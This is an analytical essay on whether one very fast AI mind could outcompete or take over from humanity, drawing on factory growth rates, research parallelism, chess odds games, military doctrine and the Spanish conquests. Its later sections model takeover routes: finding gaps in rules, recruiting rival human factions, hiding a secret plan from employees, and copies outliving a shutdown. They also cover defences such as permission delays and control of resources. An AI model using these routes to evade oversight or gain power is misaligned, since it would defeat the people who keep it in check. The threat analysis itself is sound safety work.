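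One commenter on *For FAI*, a forum post about whether molecular nanotechnology makes a good argument, said they designed new arrangements of atoms as a day job. They found it hard to believe that only a lack of intelligence stops people from making an all-purpose molecular assembler out of a few bottles of ordinary chemicals. Moving individual atoms means overcoming the strong forces that hold them together. The commenter compared the task to making any Lego structure you like by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded, and thought that even a superhuman intelligence might not manage it.

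The commenter also pointed out that the equations of quantum mechanics quickly become harder to solve as particles are added, which limits how much speed can help. If each extra particle doubled the work, 10,000 times as much calculation would let the mind handle only about 13 more particles. Chemists use approximations to reduce the work. With a common kind, the work grows roughly with the cube of the system's size, so the same extra calculation would handle a system about 22 times as large. But someone would have to check in a laboratory that the approximation was accurate enough.

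Living cells are the best evidence for the other side, since they are full of molecular machines that build things and copy themselves. But they are slow compared with Drexler's manipulators. A bacterial ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, adds about 20 building blocks per second, so a mind at s = 10,000 would wait more than eight subjective minutes for each. Some enzymes carry out around a million reactions per second, but each repeats much the same reaction. Cells therefore show that molecular machines are possible, but not that anyone can build fast ones that make whatever their owner wants.

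One forum comment is weak evidence about a whole field, and nobody has proved that the first tool is impossible. But Yudkowsky's argument works only if a mind no cleverer than a human professional could design the tool mostly by thinking and get it right within a few attempts. A professional with thousands of extra years might do it, though the chapter doesn't establish how small B could be.

### How quickly factories and robots could double

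If molecular tools take too long, a fast mind could turn to ordinary robots and factories, which can also help build more of themselves. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* interviews Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics, who used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He estimates that it could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, by the economist Robin Hanson, puts the economy's current doubling time at about fifteen years.

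Someone who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work showed that such growth was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. Binder also assumes free labour, which a single fast mind can't supply. The mind could replace many managers and designers, but people or machines would still have to do the lifting, welding and installing.

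Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but they don't consider that trend reliable because it started from such a small base. Production of arms was doubling only about every eight years.

They then compared past emergencies, such as the Second World War and the war in Ukraine, in which governments or armies suddenly needed far more of something. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which production grew each year became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. The table compares the doubling times this implies for robots with the two economic figures and with the doubling time of bacteria in ideal conditions.

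| What doubles | Doubling time | Subjective time at s = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing bacteria | 20 minutes | 4.6 months |
| Production of four-legged robots after a surge in demand | 5 to 8 months | 4,200 to 6,700 years |
| Production of arms, drones and wheeled robots after a surge | 10 to 16 months | 8,300 to 13,000 years |
| An economy with free labour | about 1 year | 10,000 years |
| Today's world economy | about 15 years | 150,000 years |

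The bacteria show why Yudkowsky looked to molecules for fast tools. Everything else in the table is so slow that speeding up the mind from 10,000 to a million times human speed would make no visible difference.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. A fast mind might therefore do better than their figures. Building times give some reason to think so. A factory that takes two years or more to build in most Western countries can take six to nine months in China, although concrete takes just as long to set there. Much of the difference must come from how people organise the work, which better planning could improve.

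But planning would not remove the need for parts and workers. Each humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes, and existing suppliers make enough for only about 500,000 such robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million a year would take the equivalent of about 20 very large car factories, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Drone production is easier to expand. After the invasion of Ukraine, small workshops raised production of one kind of drone to more than two million a year without purpose-built factories.

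A lone mind would also start from a very small base. If it controlled a millionth of the world's output and the rest of the economy stood still, its output would have to double about 20 times to catch up. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, that would take 20 years, or 200,000 years of the mind's own time.

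## Can many people thinking in parallel match one fast mind?

A fast mind would start with very little of the world's output and would be a single thinker among billions. People can't think faster, but they can assign more people to a problem. One way to compare the two sides is to count the hours of thinking each can do.

A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A mind that never rests works all 168, so even at human speed it does the hours of 4.2 employees. With a speedup of s,

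equivalent full-time workers = (168 ÷ 40) × s = 4.2 × s

At s = 10,000, the mind works as many hours as 42,000 workers, and at s = 1,000,000, as many as 4.2 million. The earlier figure of 30,000 was lower because it was based on people working eight hours every day, including weekends.

The world has far more people than that. UNESCO's latest count, in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), is 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, or about 12 million in all. The count uses full-time equivalents, which Our World in Data (2025) defines as the hours people spend on research divided by the hours they would normally work. A lecturer who spends half the week on research counts as half a researcher. UN News (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 4.9 per cent, or about 186 million people, which implies a total workforce of 3.8 billion.

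| Group | Size | Share equal to one mind at s = 10,000 | Share equal to one mind at s = 1,000,000 | Speedup needed to match the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 12 million | 1 in 290 | 1 in 3 | 2.9 million |
| Workforce | 3.8 billion | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 900 | 900 million |

The number of researchers grew by 4.4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2023. At that rate, the world gains about 44,000 researchers a month, slightly more than the number whose combined hours a mind at s = 10,000 could match.

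### One mind can split its time, but many can't merge

If 42,000 contracts each need a week of study, a mind at s = 10,000 can read them all in a week, and so can 42,000 lawyers. But the lawyers can't divide up a problem in which each step depends on the last, like the earlier thousand-hour proof. The best they can do is work on it in shifts around the clock. This allows progress up to 4.2 times as fast as one employee could make, though the time each shift spends reading the previous shift's notes reduces the gain.

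Most jobs can be divided to some extent. Suppose a job needs W hours of thought in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps needs C hours. Then

time for N people ≥ the larger of W / N and C

time for one fast mind = W / s

A team of any size needs at least C hours to finish, so a mind sped up by more than W / C will beat it if both work the same hours. The computer-checked classification of finite simple groups had 30,298 statements, with 458 in the longest chain, so W / C is only about 66 if every statement takes equally long. For the 42,000 contracts, W / C is 42,000.

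Many people thinking in parallel have an advantage in keeping watch over many things, because thousands of guards can watch thousands of doors. Speed helps the fast mind more when it has to work out a long plan.

### How much do researchers duplicate each other?

Even when a job divides well, two people may do the same part of it without knowing. Economists often allow for this with an exponent, λ (lambda), which Charles Jones used in a 1995 model of economic growth:

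effective research effort = N^λ

Doubling the effective research effort takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1, but four times as many if λ is 0.5. Economists call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect.

People working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so matching a single fast mind takes more of them than the count of hours suggests. The table shows how many, first if everyone works the same hours as the fast mind, then if they work 40 hours a week while it never stops. The last column gives the speedup at which one mind working nonstop would equal all 12 million researchers.

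| λ | People to match s = 10,000, same hours | People to match it, 40-hour week | Speedup that equals 12 million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 42,000 | 2.9 million |
| 0.75 | 215,000 | 1.5 million | 49,000 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 million | 51 million | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 100 million | 1.8 billion | 830 |

Which side is ahead at s = 10,000 depends on λ, which nobody knows with any precision. The economist Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that studies of how patents respond to research spending gave values between 0.1 and 0.6. Patents are a rough measure, since one may protect a new drug and another a small improvement to a bottle cap. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that America's research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster. That could mean λ is low, but it could also mean, as they argued, that ideas have become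 harder to find.

The lowest estimates can't apply to the whole world. At λ = 0.1, all 12 million researchers together would achieve only as much as five researchers who never duplicated each other's work. The estimates come from much smaller changes in research effort, so they are a poor guide to what happens when that effort grows ten thousandfold.

The formula also treats everyone as working on the same problem, although a geologist and a cancer specialist rarely duplicate each other's work. Suppose the 12 million researchers are spread evenly over 1,000 separate fields and λ is 0.5 within each. The 12,000 people in a field then achieve as much as 110 people whose work never overlaps. If a mind at s = 10,000 divides its time evenly among all 1,000 fields, it contributes the equivalent of 42 people to each, and humans stay ahead in every field. But if it puts all its time into one field,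 it does nearly 400 times as much there as the humans do. At λ = 0.75, it would still do 37 times as much.

A fast mind might therefore get far ahead of people in a subject it chose while falling behind them in most others, at least where the work is mostly thinking. To catch up in that subject, people would have to move researchers into it.

### Why adding people can make a project later

Moving people onto a new problem takes time. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New programmers have to learn the project, and the people teaching them can't do their own work in the meantime.

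Suppose five programmers have 20 person-weeks of work left, which would take them four weeks. Their manager adds five more people, who produce nothing for the first three weeks and each take up half of a colleague's time. After three weeks, 12.5 person-weeks remain, which take the ten people another week and a quarter, so the project finishes a quarter of a week late. If the original five had 100 person-weeks left, though, the same five recruits would cut the remaining time from 20 weeks to just over 12.

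Brooks admitted that he was oversimplifying "outrageously" when he said that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New recruits do help if they have enough time to contribute more work than their training takes up. Humanity would likewise have trouble using its numbers against a plan that lasted a week, but much less trouble if the plan lasted five years.

Communication also slows large groups down. Ten people form 45 pairs, while 42,000 form about 880 million, so large organisations can't have everyone talk to everyone else and pass messages through managers instead. If each manager supervises ten people, an organisation of 42,000 needs about five levels. If each level takes a day to pass on a message, news from the bottom takes about five days to reach the top, which a mind at s = 10,000 would experience as 137 years.

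### Kasparov against 58,000 people

A 1999 chess game tested what many people can achieve by coordinating. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played against "the World", a team anyone could join over the internet. Microsoft (1999), which organised the game, counted more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries. Kasparov made a move every 48 hours, and the team then had 24 hours to vote on its reply. The game began on 21 June and lasted four months. Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51 per cent of the team voted to resign.

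The World played far better than its average member could have. Nielsen recounts in *Kasparov versus the World* that Kasparov often couldn't tell who was winning, and that the game swung decisively in his favour only after move 51. More than 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Some were very weak players, and 2.4 per cent of voters once chose an illegal move.

Nielsen gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old who had recently become the US women's champion and was one of four official advisers. Krush collected ideas from the team's forum and from stronger players, then published them as a tree of possible moves and replies. This saved people from analysing lines that others had already refuted. From move 10 to move 50, the team always played the move Krush recommended.

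Nielsen concludes that large groups can solve creative problems beyond any member's reach. Some readers thought the crowd had contributed very little. One guessed that two grandmasters clearly weaker than Kasparov would be about equal to him if they analysed together at a move a day, and that three would be favourites. On this view, the thousands of other voters mattered only because enough of them followed good advice. Nielsen replied that many people had made small contributions, which reached the board through Krush.

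The game doesn't test speed, because Kasparov had about as long to think about each move as the World did. His advantages were that he was the better player, could read much of the team's discussion, and had strong advisers of his own. Both sides used chess programs.

The slow pace may also explain part of the World's success. The reader who doubted the crowd had begun playing at about a move a day against people rated 1,000 points lower. He could have beaten them blindfolded in an ordinary game, but at this pace he found it much harder, because they could consult books and try out moves on a board. If a day per move helps weak players that much, the World's resistance is partly evidence that thinking time matters, and a fast mind would have plenty of it.

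### When more voters don't help

Chess.com has since held four similar games. TarjeiJS lists them, along with the original, in *Judit Polgar Crushes The World, Checkmates 77,000 Players In 27 Moves*.

| Player | Year | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1999 | 58,000 | Kasparov won |
| Viswanathan Anand | 2024 | nearly 70,000 | Anand won |
| Magnus Carlsen | 2025 | 143,000 | Draw |
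| Levy Rozman | 2025 | 225,000 | Rozman won |
| Judit Polgar | 2026 | 77,000 | Polgar won |

The largest crowd lost to Rozman, the weakest of the individual players. He is an International Master, one title below grandmaster, while Carlsen was ranked first in the world.

The crowd that drew with Carlsen nearly gave away a piece on move five. According to TarjeiJS's report on that game, 35 per cent voted for the blunder, which lost by only 700 votes. Afterwards the players organised their discussion better. They listed moves that might lose the game and agreed in advance on replies to Carlsen's likely moves.

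Rozman's opponents also had coaches and a forum, but most voters ignored them. TarjeiJS's *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* quotes one coach who joked that the majority had "capturing fever". One of the team's best moves won by just 17 votes.

A result about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 helps explain these games. Suppose 1,001 people each choose independently between a good move and a bad one. If each has a 55 per cent chance of picking the good move, the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority is almost always wrong. Adding voters therefore helps a crowd on questions that most people get right, but makes it more likely to err when a mistake is tempting enough to fool most of them. Polgar won after an opening error that she thought almost any player below master level might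 make.

Companies and governments usually try to find the people who know the answer to a technical question and let them decide, rather than putting it to a vote of everyone interested. The World more or less did this with Krush.

### Different people make different mistakes

A group can still be more accurate than its members if their errors cancel out. Suppose N estimates are equally accurate, and c measures how far their errors agree, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Then

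error of the average = error of one estimate × √(c + (1 − c) / N)

If 1,000 people each make an estimate and the correlation between their errors is c = 0.1, the average has about a third of the error of a single estimate. One mind could also make 1,000 estimates, but their errors would probably be much more correlated. At c = 0.8, averaging removes only about a tenth of the error, and even a million estimates would do hardly any better.

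In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess the answers to factual questions, then to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses helped about a tenth as much as adding another person's guess if the second came immediately, and about a third as much if it came three weeks later. A mind running at s = 10,000 would experience three weeks in about three minutes, so it could wait that long before guessing again, but it would still gain less than by asking someone else.

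Forecasting benefits from both careful thought and combining many people's judgments. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a tournament in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. The best volunteers had no special expertise in most of the questions, yet they beat professional analysts who had access to secret information. They predicted events 300 days ahead better than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead. Their methods included breaking a question into parts and asking what would have to happen for the answer to be yes. A fast mind could do that thoroughly for thousands of questions a day. The tournament's best methods for combining many people's forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 86 per cent of daily forecasts.

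A fast mind could also ask people for their opinions, and might combine them better than anyone else. But it would still rely on the variety of their views, and it would have to wait for them to answer at human speed.

### What people know because of where they are

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, however good its calculations, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper may know which vessel is about to sail half empty, or an estate agent about an opportunity that will last a week. Hayek wrote that such facts are never "given" to a single mind that could work out their implications.

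Prices help people act on each other's knowledge without collecting it in one place. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less of it, and few of them need to know about the mine.

Hayek was arguing against planners who think at ordinary speed, but his argument applies at any speed. A mind that considers every possible cargo route still doesn't know which ship is half empty until someone tells it. This is the same limit on learning from fixed evidence, applied to a whole society.

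A fast mind has ways around this that no planner had in 1945. It can follow prices in every market. Companies also now record many local facts, such as the space left on ships, in databases that it might buy access to or break into. It could also ask people directly. By Lawrence's figure of 60 bits a second, a mind at s = 10,000 could listen to 10,000 people at once. But that is only about one person in 800,000, and people often can't explain what they know, such as when a nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before any instrument shows it.

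People can also go and look. Forty-two thousand people can inspect 42,000 warehouses in the same hour, while a single mind needs a camera, a robot or an employee in each. If it hires employees, it gains hands and eyes but also witnesses. Suppose a secret plan needs 1,000 employees, and each has a one in a thousand chance each month of becoming suspicious enough to tell someone. The chance that nobody does so in a year is

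0.999^(1,000 × 12) ≈ 0.000006

or about 1 in 160,000. With ten employees, it would be 89 per cent. Real employees are not independent, and the mind could divide the work so that each task looked innocent. It would have plenty of time to design such a scheme. However, s doesn't appear in the calculation, so the mind would have to lower the number of witnesses, their chance of becoming suspicious or the length of the plan.

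### Could one project outpace everyone else?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a broader version of this question in 2008 and later in person. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could quickly become more powerful than the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, calls this the "Foom Debate", after a nickname for a sudden AI takeoff.

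Hanson thought it very unlikely that one project could pull away from everyone else. Any company or laboratory gets most of its tools, parts and ideas from outsiders, and its own discoveries soon spread to rivals. Farming and industry each made economies grow much faster, but the people who had them first couldn't keep them to themselves. To pull away, a project would have to produce more useful improvements than the rest of the world combined, and its rivals would have to be unable to buy or copy them.

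The guide gives an example of how little most organisations contribute to their own progress. If Google makes internet searches 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its time. Its next improvement arrives very slightly sooner, but almost everything else it needs still comes from outside.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI which improved its own thinking would be unlike any company. A chip designer gets better computers each year but still has the same brain, while each improvement would give the AI a better brain. He pointed out that fairly modest changes to an ape's brain had led to humans, and other apes hadn't kept up. He also doubted that rivals could easily buy the AI's improvements, because these might work only in a mind of the same design.

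Hanson's argument is more convincing against a mind that is merely fast. Yudkowsky's comparison with apes depends on better thinking, but a merely fast mind thinks no better than a human does. It would also add very little to the world's total research hours.

Part of Yudkowsky's reply still applies, though. A fast mind can read what other researchers publish and keep its own results secret, so it never has to fall behind them in published science. It also wouldn't need to outproduce the world in every field if one subject, such as finding flaws in software, gave it enough power for its purpose. It could put all its time into that subject and might be far ahead there. Hanson's history of shared progress is weaker evidence about a lead that has to last only a few weeks, because rivals may need longer than that to copy the work behind it.

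### An argument that depends on numbers

Some of the best-known arguments for AI's power avoid these problems by assuming many minds. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes post by the writer and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than people to overpower them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one, so Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

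That many copies would be more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and their numbers might reach billions. Karnofsky thinks that skilled AIs about as numerous as humans would threaten civilization if they worked together against people.

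Speed isn't essential to this. If 300 million copies thought at human speed without a break, they would work as many hours as 1.26 billion full-time workers, a third of the world's workforce. A single mind would need a speedup of s = 300 million to do as much thinking. At s = 10,000, it would match only 10,000 of the copies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again expects millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million of them would work as many hours as 42 to 420 million human workers, or 3.5 to 35 times as many as all the world's researchers. Speed contributes a lot to that total, but a single mind at 100 times human speed would work only as many hours as 420 people.

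Copies of a single mind would share some of its weaknesses. They would tend to make the same mistakes and might duplicate each other's research. But they could work in many places at once and learn different things from the people they dealt with. Karnofsky imagines them spread throughout the economy, with some operating robots or weapons and others recruiting human allies. The copies might also survive if people shut down some of their computers, while a lone fast mind could lose everything if its only machine were shut down.

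## Can a slow opponent with the stronger position hold out?

People would start with control of nearly everything, including the only machine the fast mind runs on, which they could shut down. They own the land, factories and power stations, command the armies, and make and enforce the laws. The argument for speed depends on people being unable to respond in time, but a side that starts far enough ahead may not need to respond quickly.

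Games are a good place to test this, because an experimenter can change one side's speed or starting position and leave everything else alone.

### A slow player in StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather minerals, construct buildings, train armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Players don't take turns, so a slow player gets less done. In late 2024, a LessWrong user had the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo play against the easiest of the game's built-in opponents. The model read written descriptions of the game and wrote back orders, taking about six seconds per answer. The experimenter then added delays, which slowed the model without making its decisions worse.

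| Average time per answer | Slowdown | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | none | 10 |
| 12 seconds | 2 times | 10 |
| 18 seconds | 3 times | 9 |
| 25 seconds | 4 times | 7 |
| 31 seconds | 5 times | 2 |
| 37 seconds | 6 times | 0 |

After a sixfold slowdown, a player that had won every game lost every game. Even the original six-second delay hurt its play. In an earlier study, in which the game paused for each answer, the same model won 11 of 20 games against a much harder built-in player. When the experimenter let the game keep running, the model won none.

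A slow player can lose a battle even with plenty of resources. Nearly fourteen minutes into one game, the slow model had 12,120 minerals to spend, but its army consisted of 32 worker units. It identified the need for soldiers and gave sensible orders, but still lost the battle.

A reader objected that the model had never trained at these speeds, so it may have played worse than a slow player needs to. A player used to being slow would rely on base defences that fire without orders, and would concentrate on its economy and long-term strategy. The reader warned that such tests could make slowed-down AIs look less capable, and therefore safer, than they are. The experimenter replied that a model with better reasoning might notice it was too slow and change its strategy on its own, but didn't test such a model.

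I find the objection convincing, and ten games per setting is a small sample. The experiment shows that a slow player can lose to a much worse one when both must keep giving orders. But neither side had a head start, so it doesn't show what happens when the slow player begins with most of the map.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess is the better test of a head start because one player can begin with one piece fewer. A fast player also gets only one move per turn, so speed helps only by giving them more time to think about each move.

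When both players are equally good, the one missing a piece loses. In Rebel 13's *Experiments*, the engine Stockfish 11 lost all 200 games to a copy of itself when it started without a knight. Judging by its results against 30 opponents, playing without the knight lowered its rating by about 1,050 points. The last of four doublings of its thinking time tested in 2021 added 54 points. If every further doubling added as much, it would need to think about 260,000 times as long to make up for the knight. Even that may not be enough, because no amount of thinking can save a position that is lost against good enough play.

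People make more mistakes than Stockfish does, so a missing piece matters less against them. Since late 2023, the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free engine far stronger than any human, have let it play people with some of its own pieces missing. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) gives the rook results in the table, and *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) gives the score against Aleksandr Lenderman. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, posted the other results in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

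| Leela plays without | Time for each human player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Very strong players of one-minute chess | 338, 50, 58 |
| Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 8, 1, 0 |
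| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | 1, 5, 2 |

Benjamin is a weaker player than Caruana but did far better because he had time to think. Over a 40-move game he had about two minutes per move, while Leela usually took 1 to 1.5 seconds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that more time generally helps the side with more material.

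When time is short, even one extra second per move matters. Kaufman writes that the best players can beat a queenless Leela only if they get two minutes instead of one, or an extra second per move. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a 2026 contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes plus a second per move, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. Without the extra second, Leela's results were more than 100 rating points better.

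Leela is a better player as well as a faster one, so these games don't isolate the effect of speed. But they do allow a rough estimate of what speed alone is worth to a human. Kaufman found that people played about 600 rating points better against a rookless Leela with 90 minutes than with three, which is about 25 times as much thinking time. He also estimates that, in long games, an evenly matched opponent is rated about 2,600 when Leela starts without a knight and 2,400 when it starts without a rook. He values the knight at three pawns and the rook at four, so a pawn is worth about 200 points and a 25-fold speedup is worth about three pawns, or one knight.

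His advice for the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura leads to the same answer. In the thread *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Kaufman suggests that in a fair match Leela would start without a knight if Nakamura had ten minutes plus five seconds a move, but without a rook if he had three minutes plus two seconds a move. Tripling the thinking time therefore makes up for one pawn, so multiplying it by 25, which is about three triplings, makes up for about three pawns. Another forum member doubted that the extra time could help Nakamura that much.

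A higher speedup wouldn't necessarily help much more. Leela probably plays better than a human would after thinking for years about each move, yet a strong grandmaster with 90 minutes and an extra knight can hold it to an even score. The handicap Leela can overcome may still grow. Training its networks for particular missing pieces made them much stronger, according to a post in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The post also supports the objection to the StarCraft experiment. Another forum member, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), notes that the bots choose the trickiest move instead of the soundest, which works well against people but probably not against other engines.

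A weak player can hold out too, but needs a bigger material advantage. In titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an amateur rated about 1,100 estimates winning 2 per cent of games against the chess engine Stockfish when it played without a rook, half when it played without two bishops, and 90 per cent when it played without its queen.

A lead also does little good if the side that has it is careless. Nobody in Jerusalem beat the rookless Leela with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, and some people lost with scores above 90. The winners simplified the position by exchanging pieces, while Leela kept it as complicated as possible. But people already control the world, so they need only a draw to stay in control, and Benjamin avoided defeat in seven of eight games.

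Humanity's lead over one mind with no money, land or followers is much greater than being a queen ahead in chess. But people, unlike chess pieces, can change sides.

### Boyd's decision cycle

Many soldiers believe that speed can beat a stronger position, largely because of the American fighter pilot John Boyd. He described fighting as a loop in which each side observes what is happening, works out what it means, decides what to do and acts. A side that gets through this loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change. The opponent's actions fit the situation less and less, until the opponent panics or gives up.

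Boyd's best-known example was the Korean War, in which American F-86 Sabres supposedly shot down ten MiG-15s for every Sabre lost. This seemed odd, because the MiG could climb and accelerate better. Boyd's explanation was that American pilots got through the loop faster, because the Sabre's bubble canopy gave them a better view and its hydraulic controls let them switch manoeuvres more quickly.

Historians now think the ratio was much lower. Robinson's *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* collects their estimates, the highest of which is 8.2 to one and the lowest between 1.1 and 1.5 to one. One estimate is 1.4 to one against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine to one against all other MiGs. The Sabre had the same canopy and controls in both cases, so most of the difference presumably came from the pilots. Americans also attacked MiGs during takeoff and landing, and some MiGs crashed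 because they became unstable at very high speed.

Brown, a US Marine officer who has written a book about Boyd, disputes the Korean origin of the idea. In *Opportunity Lost* (Brown, 2021), a critical review of an earlier book by Robinson, he reproduces a note in which Boyd wrote that the loop came from later flight tests of the prototypes of the F-16 and its rival. If so, the lower kill ratio doesn't refute the theory. But Robinson shows that Boyd and his followers used the Korean example prominently for years, and without it the theory has much less evidence.

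Boyd's idea would help a fast mind most in a short fight between nearly equal sides. Suppose a pilot needs two seconds to see and decide, and the aircraft needs three seconds to turn. A pilot who could see and decide instantly would cut the loop from five seconds to three, which could easily win a dogfight. But thinking faster would not speed up the delivery of fuel or new aircraft, which can decide a war.

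### Who conquered Mexico?

When Yudkowsky and Soares bring up the Spanish conquistadors in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they don't mention disease or local allies.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The following year, the people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, drove him out and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. When Cortés besieged the city in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other places, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Even then, the city held out for more than two months.

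Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Peru in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother, which broke out after their father died, possibly in an epidemic. Local peoples who resented Inca rule joined the Spanish. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains for another forty years.

Steel, horses and guns gave the Spanish an advantage, as did the planning behind Pizarro's ambush. But the Spanish didn't think faster than their opponents, and a mind whose only advantage is speed wouldn't bring new weapons or a new disease.

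Cortés's allies are the more worrying part of the comparison. He didn't have to defeat everyone in Mexico, because many groups there wanted to defeat each other. Humanity has a very strong position, but no one controls all of it either. A fast mind could read about every rivalry in the world and talk to thousands of possible partners at once. Each might think, as the Tlaxcalans probably did, that they were using the newcomer for their own purposes.

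Finding allies is much quicker than getting them to act. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they joined him, and the conquest took two years, which would be about 20,000 subjective years for a mind with a speedup of s = 10,000.

### Making a fast mind wait

A slow society can protect itself by making important actions wait for permission. If a project needs n permissions in a row, and each takes P days, then

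waiting time = n × P

The formula doesn't include speed. For example, American law makes companies wait 30 days after notifying the government of a large merger, which is about 820 subjective years at s = 10,000.

The default outcome of a review matters as much as its length, because slowness protects people only when nothing can go ahead without approval. Merging companies may go ahead after 30 days unless regulators ask for more information or go to court, so a regulator that is too slow loses the chance to stop them easily. A new drug, by contrast, can't go on sale until regulators approve it, however long they take.

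Rules can also act before anyone has time to think, like StarCraft defences that fire without orders. During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the main share-index futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. A mind at s = 10,000 would have had nearly fourteen hours to think during the pause, but couldn't have traded that contract.

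The third protection is control of resources. A fast mind can't run without electricity, and it can't spend money that a bank won't release. Engineers can give a system access only to what it needs, and design equipment to switch to a safe state when something goes wrong. If access also expires unless somebody renews it, the mind has to keep people's approval, not just avoid their attention.

Such rules protect the slower side only if they cover what the faster mind does and someone notices when they don't. In the Flash Crash, the five-second pause covered futures but not individual shares, some of which briefly sold for a penny. Regulators later added pauses for individual shares.

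A fast mind would be unusually good at finding such gaps. Suppose rules block 99 out of every 100 ways to do something, and the mind studies 300 ways for a subjective month each. At s = 10,000, this takes 22 hours. If the ways are independent, the chance that the rules block all 300 is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about one in twenty. The committee that wrote the rules might not have met again by then.

But one gap usually gives the mind only one advantage, and people can close the gap once they see what happened. To gain lasting power, the mind would need one gap after another while its opponents became more suspicious. It could avoid suspicion by lawfully earning money and buying companies, as people do, but its wealth would then take years to grow, which gives people time to notice. Software is the main exception, because a mind can work at its own speed there and do a lot of damage before anyone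 responds.

Requiring permission also slows work down, so people are tempted to drop the requirement. A company that checks every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a tired official may approve whatever arrives. If its opponents abandon a rule to save time, a fast mind doesn't have to get past it.

### Does power follow from better thinking?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about AI should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, instead of intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge and tools. On this view, a very capable AI becomes dangerous only if people let it gain power, and they have many ways to prevent that.

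Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slowness is an important human limitation and helps explain why computers dominate chess. But they think speed rarely matters elsewhere, because most work doesn't need fast reactions or long, fast calculations. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests, since people are already close to the limit in both.

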